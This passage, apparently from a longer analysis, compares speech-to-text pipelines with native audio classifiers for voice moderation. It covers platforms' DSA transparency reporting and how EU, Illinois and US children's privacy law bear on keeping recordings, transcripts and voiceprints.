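YouTube's figures, taken literally, mean that its systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violations but were 98.9 percent accurate, presumably because nearly everything they checked was harmless. YouTube may have calculated the share of violations caught, or recall, in an unusual way. The figures don't separate speech from text or images, so nobody can use them to compare a pipeline with a native classifier.

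Only Facebook and Instagram reported on all 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content. A pipeline has a small practical advantage here because it often identifies the language to transcribe the speech, while a native classifier may need a separate language detector.

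Statements of reasons can also be unreliable about automation. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark any individual statement as fully automated.

To measure an error rate, a platform needs people to label a sample of its decisions. If they label transcripts, they will count the farming case as a correct decision, because the transcript contains a threat. The published error rate would then leave out the recogniser's mistakes. A platform therefore needs some recordings to report its error rate accurately under either design, and the DSA doesn't favour either one.

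### Keeping recordings and voiceprints

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, lets a company keep personal data, including an identifiable person's voice, only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. Handling complaints can qualify, but a company can't keep data just in case it is useful. The GDPR also lets people ask a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. The suspended player could use that right to stop the platform from deleting her clip.

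Stricter rules apply to voiceprints, measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. The GDPR generally prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Illinois law requires a company to get a written release before it collects a voiceprint. The company must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

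COPPA, the American children's privacy rule, covers services aimed at children under 13 and services whose operators know they have users that young. It treats a recording of a child's voice as personal information, so these services generally need a parent's consent to collect one. Amendments that took effect in 2025 also made voiceprints personal information and banned keeping children's data indefinitely. A service can skip consent if it uses a recording only to answer a child's request and deletes it immediately afterwards. That exception suits an assistant that turns a spoken question into text, but a platform that keeps clips for appeals couldn't rely on it.

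None of these laws requires or bans either design. A pipeline still has to receive the voice, so producing text doesn't exempt it from the rules. What the system measures and what the company stores matter more. A classifier that only scores threats doesn't identify anybody, but AudioGuard's sound path uses an encoder built to recognise speakers and compares voices with those of public figures. An operator that stored the encoder's vectors, or used them to spot a banned player's new account, would probably be handling voiceprints. Kang and colleagues call for more research on the privacy effects of detecting who is speaking.

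Storing vectors instead of recordings would leave reviewers with nothing to listen to, and some vectors can still identify the speaker. However, the classifier that Ranjan and colleagues built computes its score from one averaged vector, so saving that vector would be enough to repeat the last step of the decision.

A transcript exposes less than a recording because it can't be used to clone a voice and it leaves out relatives talking in the next room. But it still contains any names, addresses and confessions that the recogniser picked up, and text is much easier to search than audio. A transcript can also attribute words to people who never said them. Once the platform deletes the recording, the transcript is the only evidence of what the player said, so nobody can prove such an error.

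A platform can limit the exposure by keeping only the clips behind decisions it may have to defend. Roblox reported 1.1 million hours of voice communication a day, and the English figures for the second version of its classifier imply that it would flag about 2.7 percent of clips. If flagged clips are of average length, six months of them would total about 5.4 million hours, compared with about 200 million for all voice communication. At 16 kilobits per second, a low rate for compressed speech, the flagged clips would take up roughly 39 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Storing them is therefore cheap, so privacy is a better reason than cost to delete recordings.

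Keeping only flagged clips would fail people who report abuse that the system missed. They can also complain if the platform rejects their report, but the recording may be gone by then. The platform could temporarily hold the last few minutes of each conversation and save them only if someone files a report. It could also restrict access to saved clips, log each playback, and delete the clips once the period for complaints and disputes ends.

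If the platform has already deleted the farming player's clip, the reviewer has only the word "family" and her denial to go on. A platform that deletes recordings early should give users the benefit of the doubt in such cases, or issue only warnings when it can't produce the recording.
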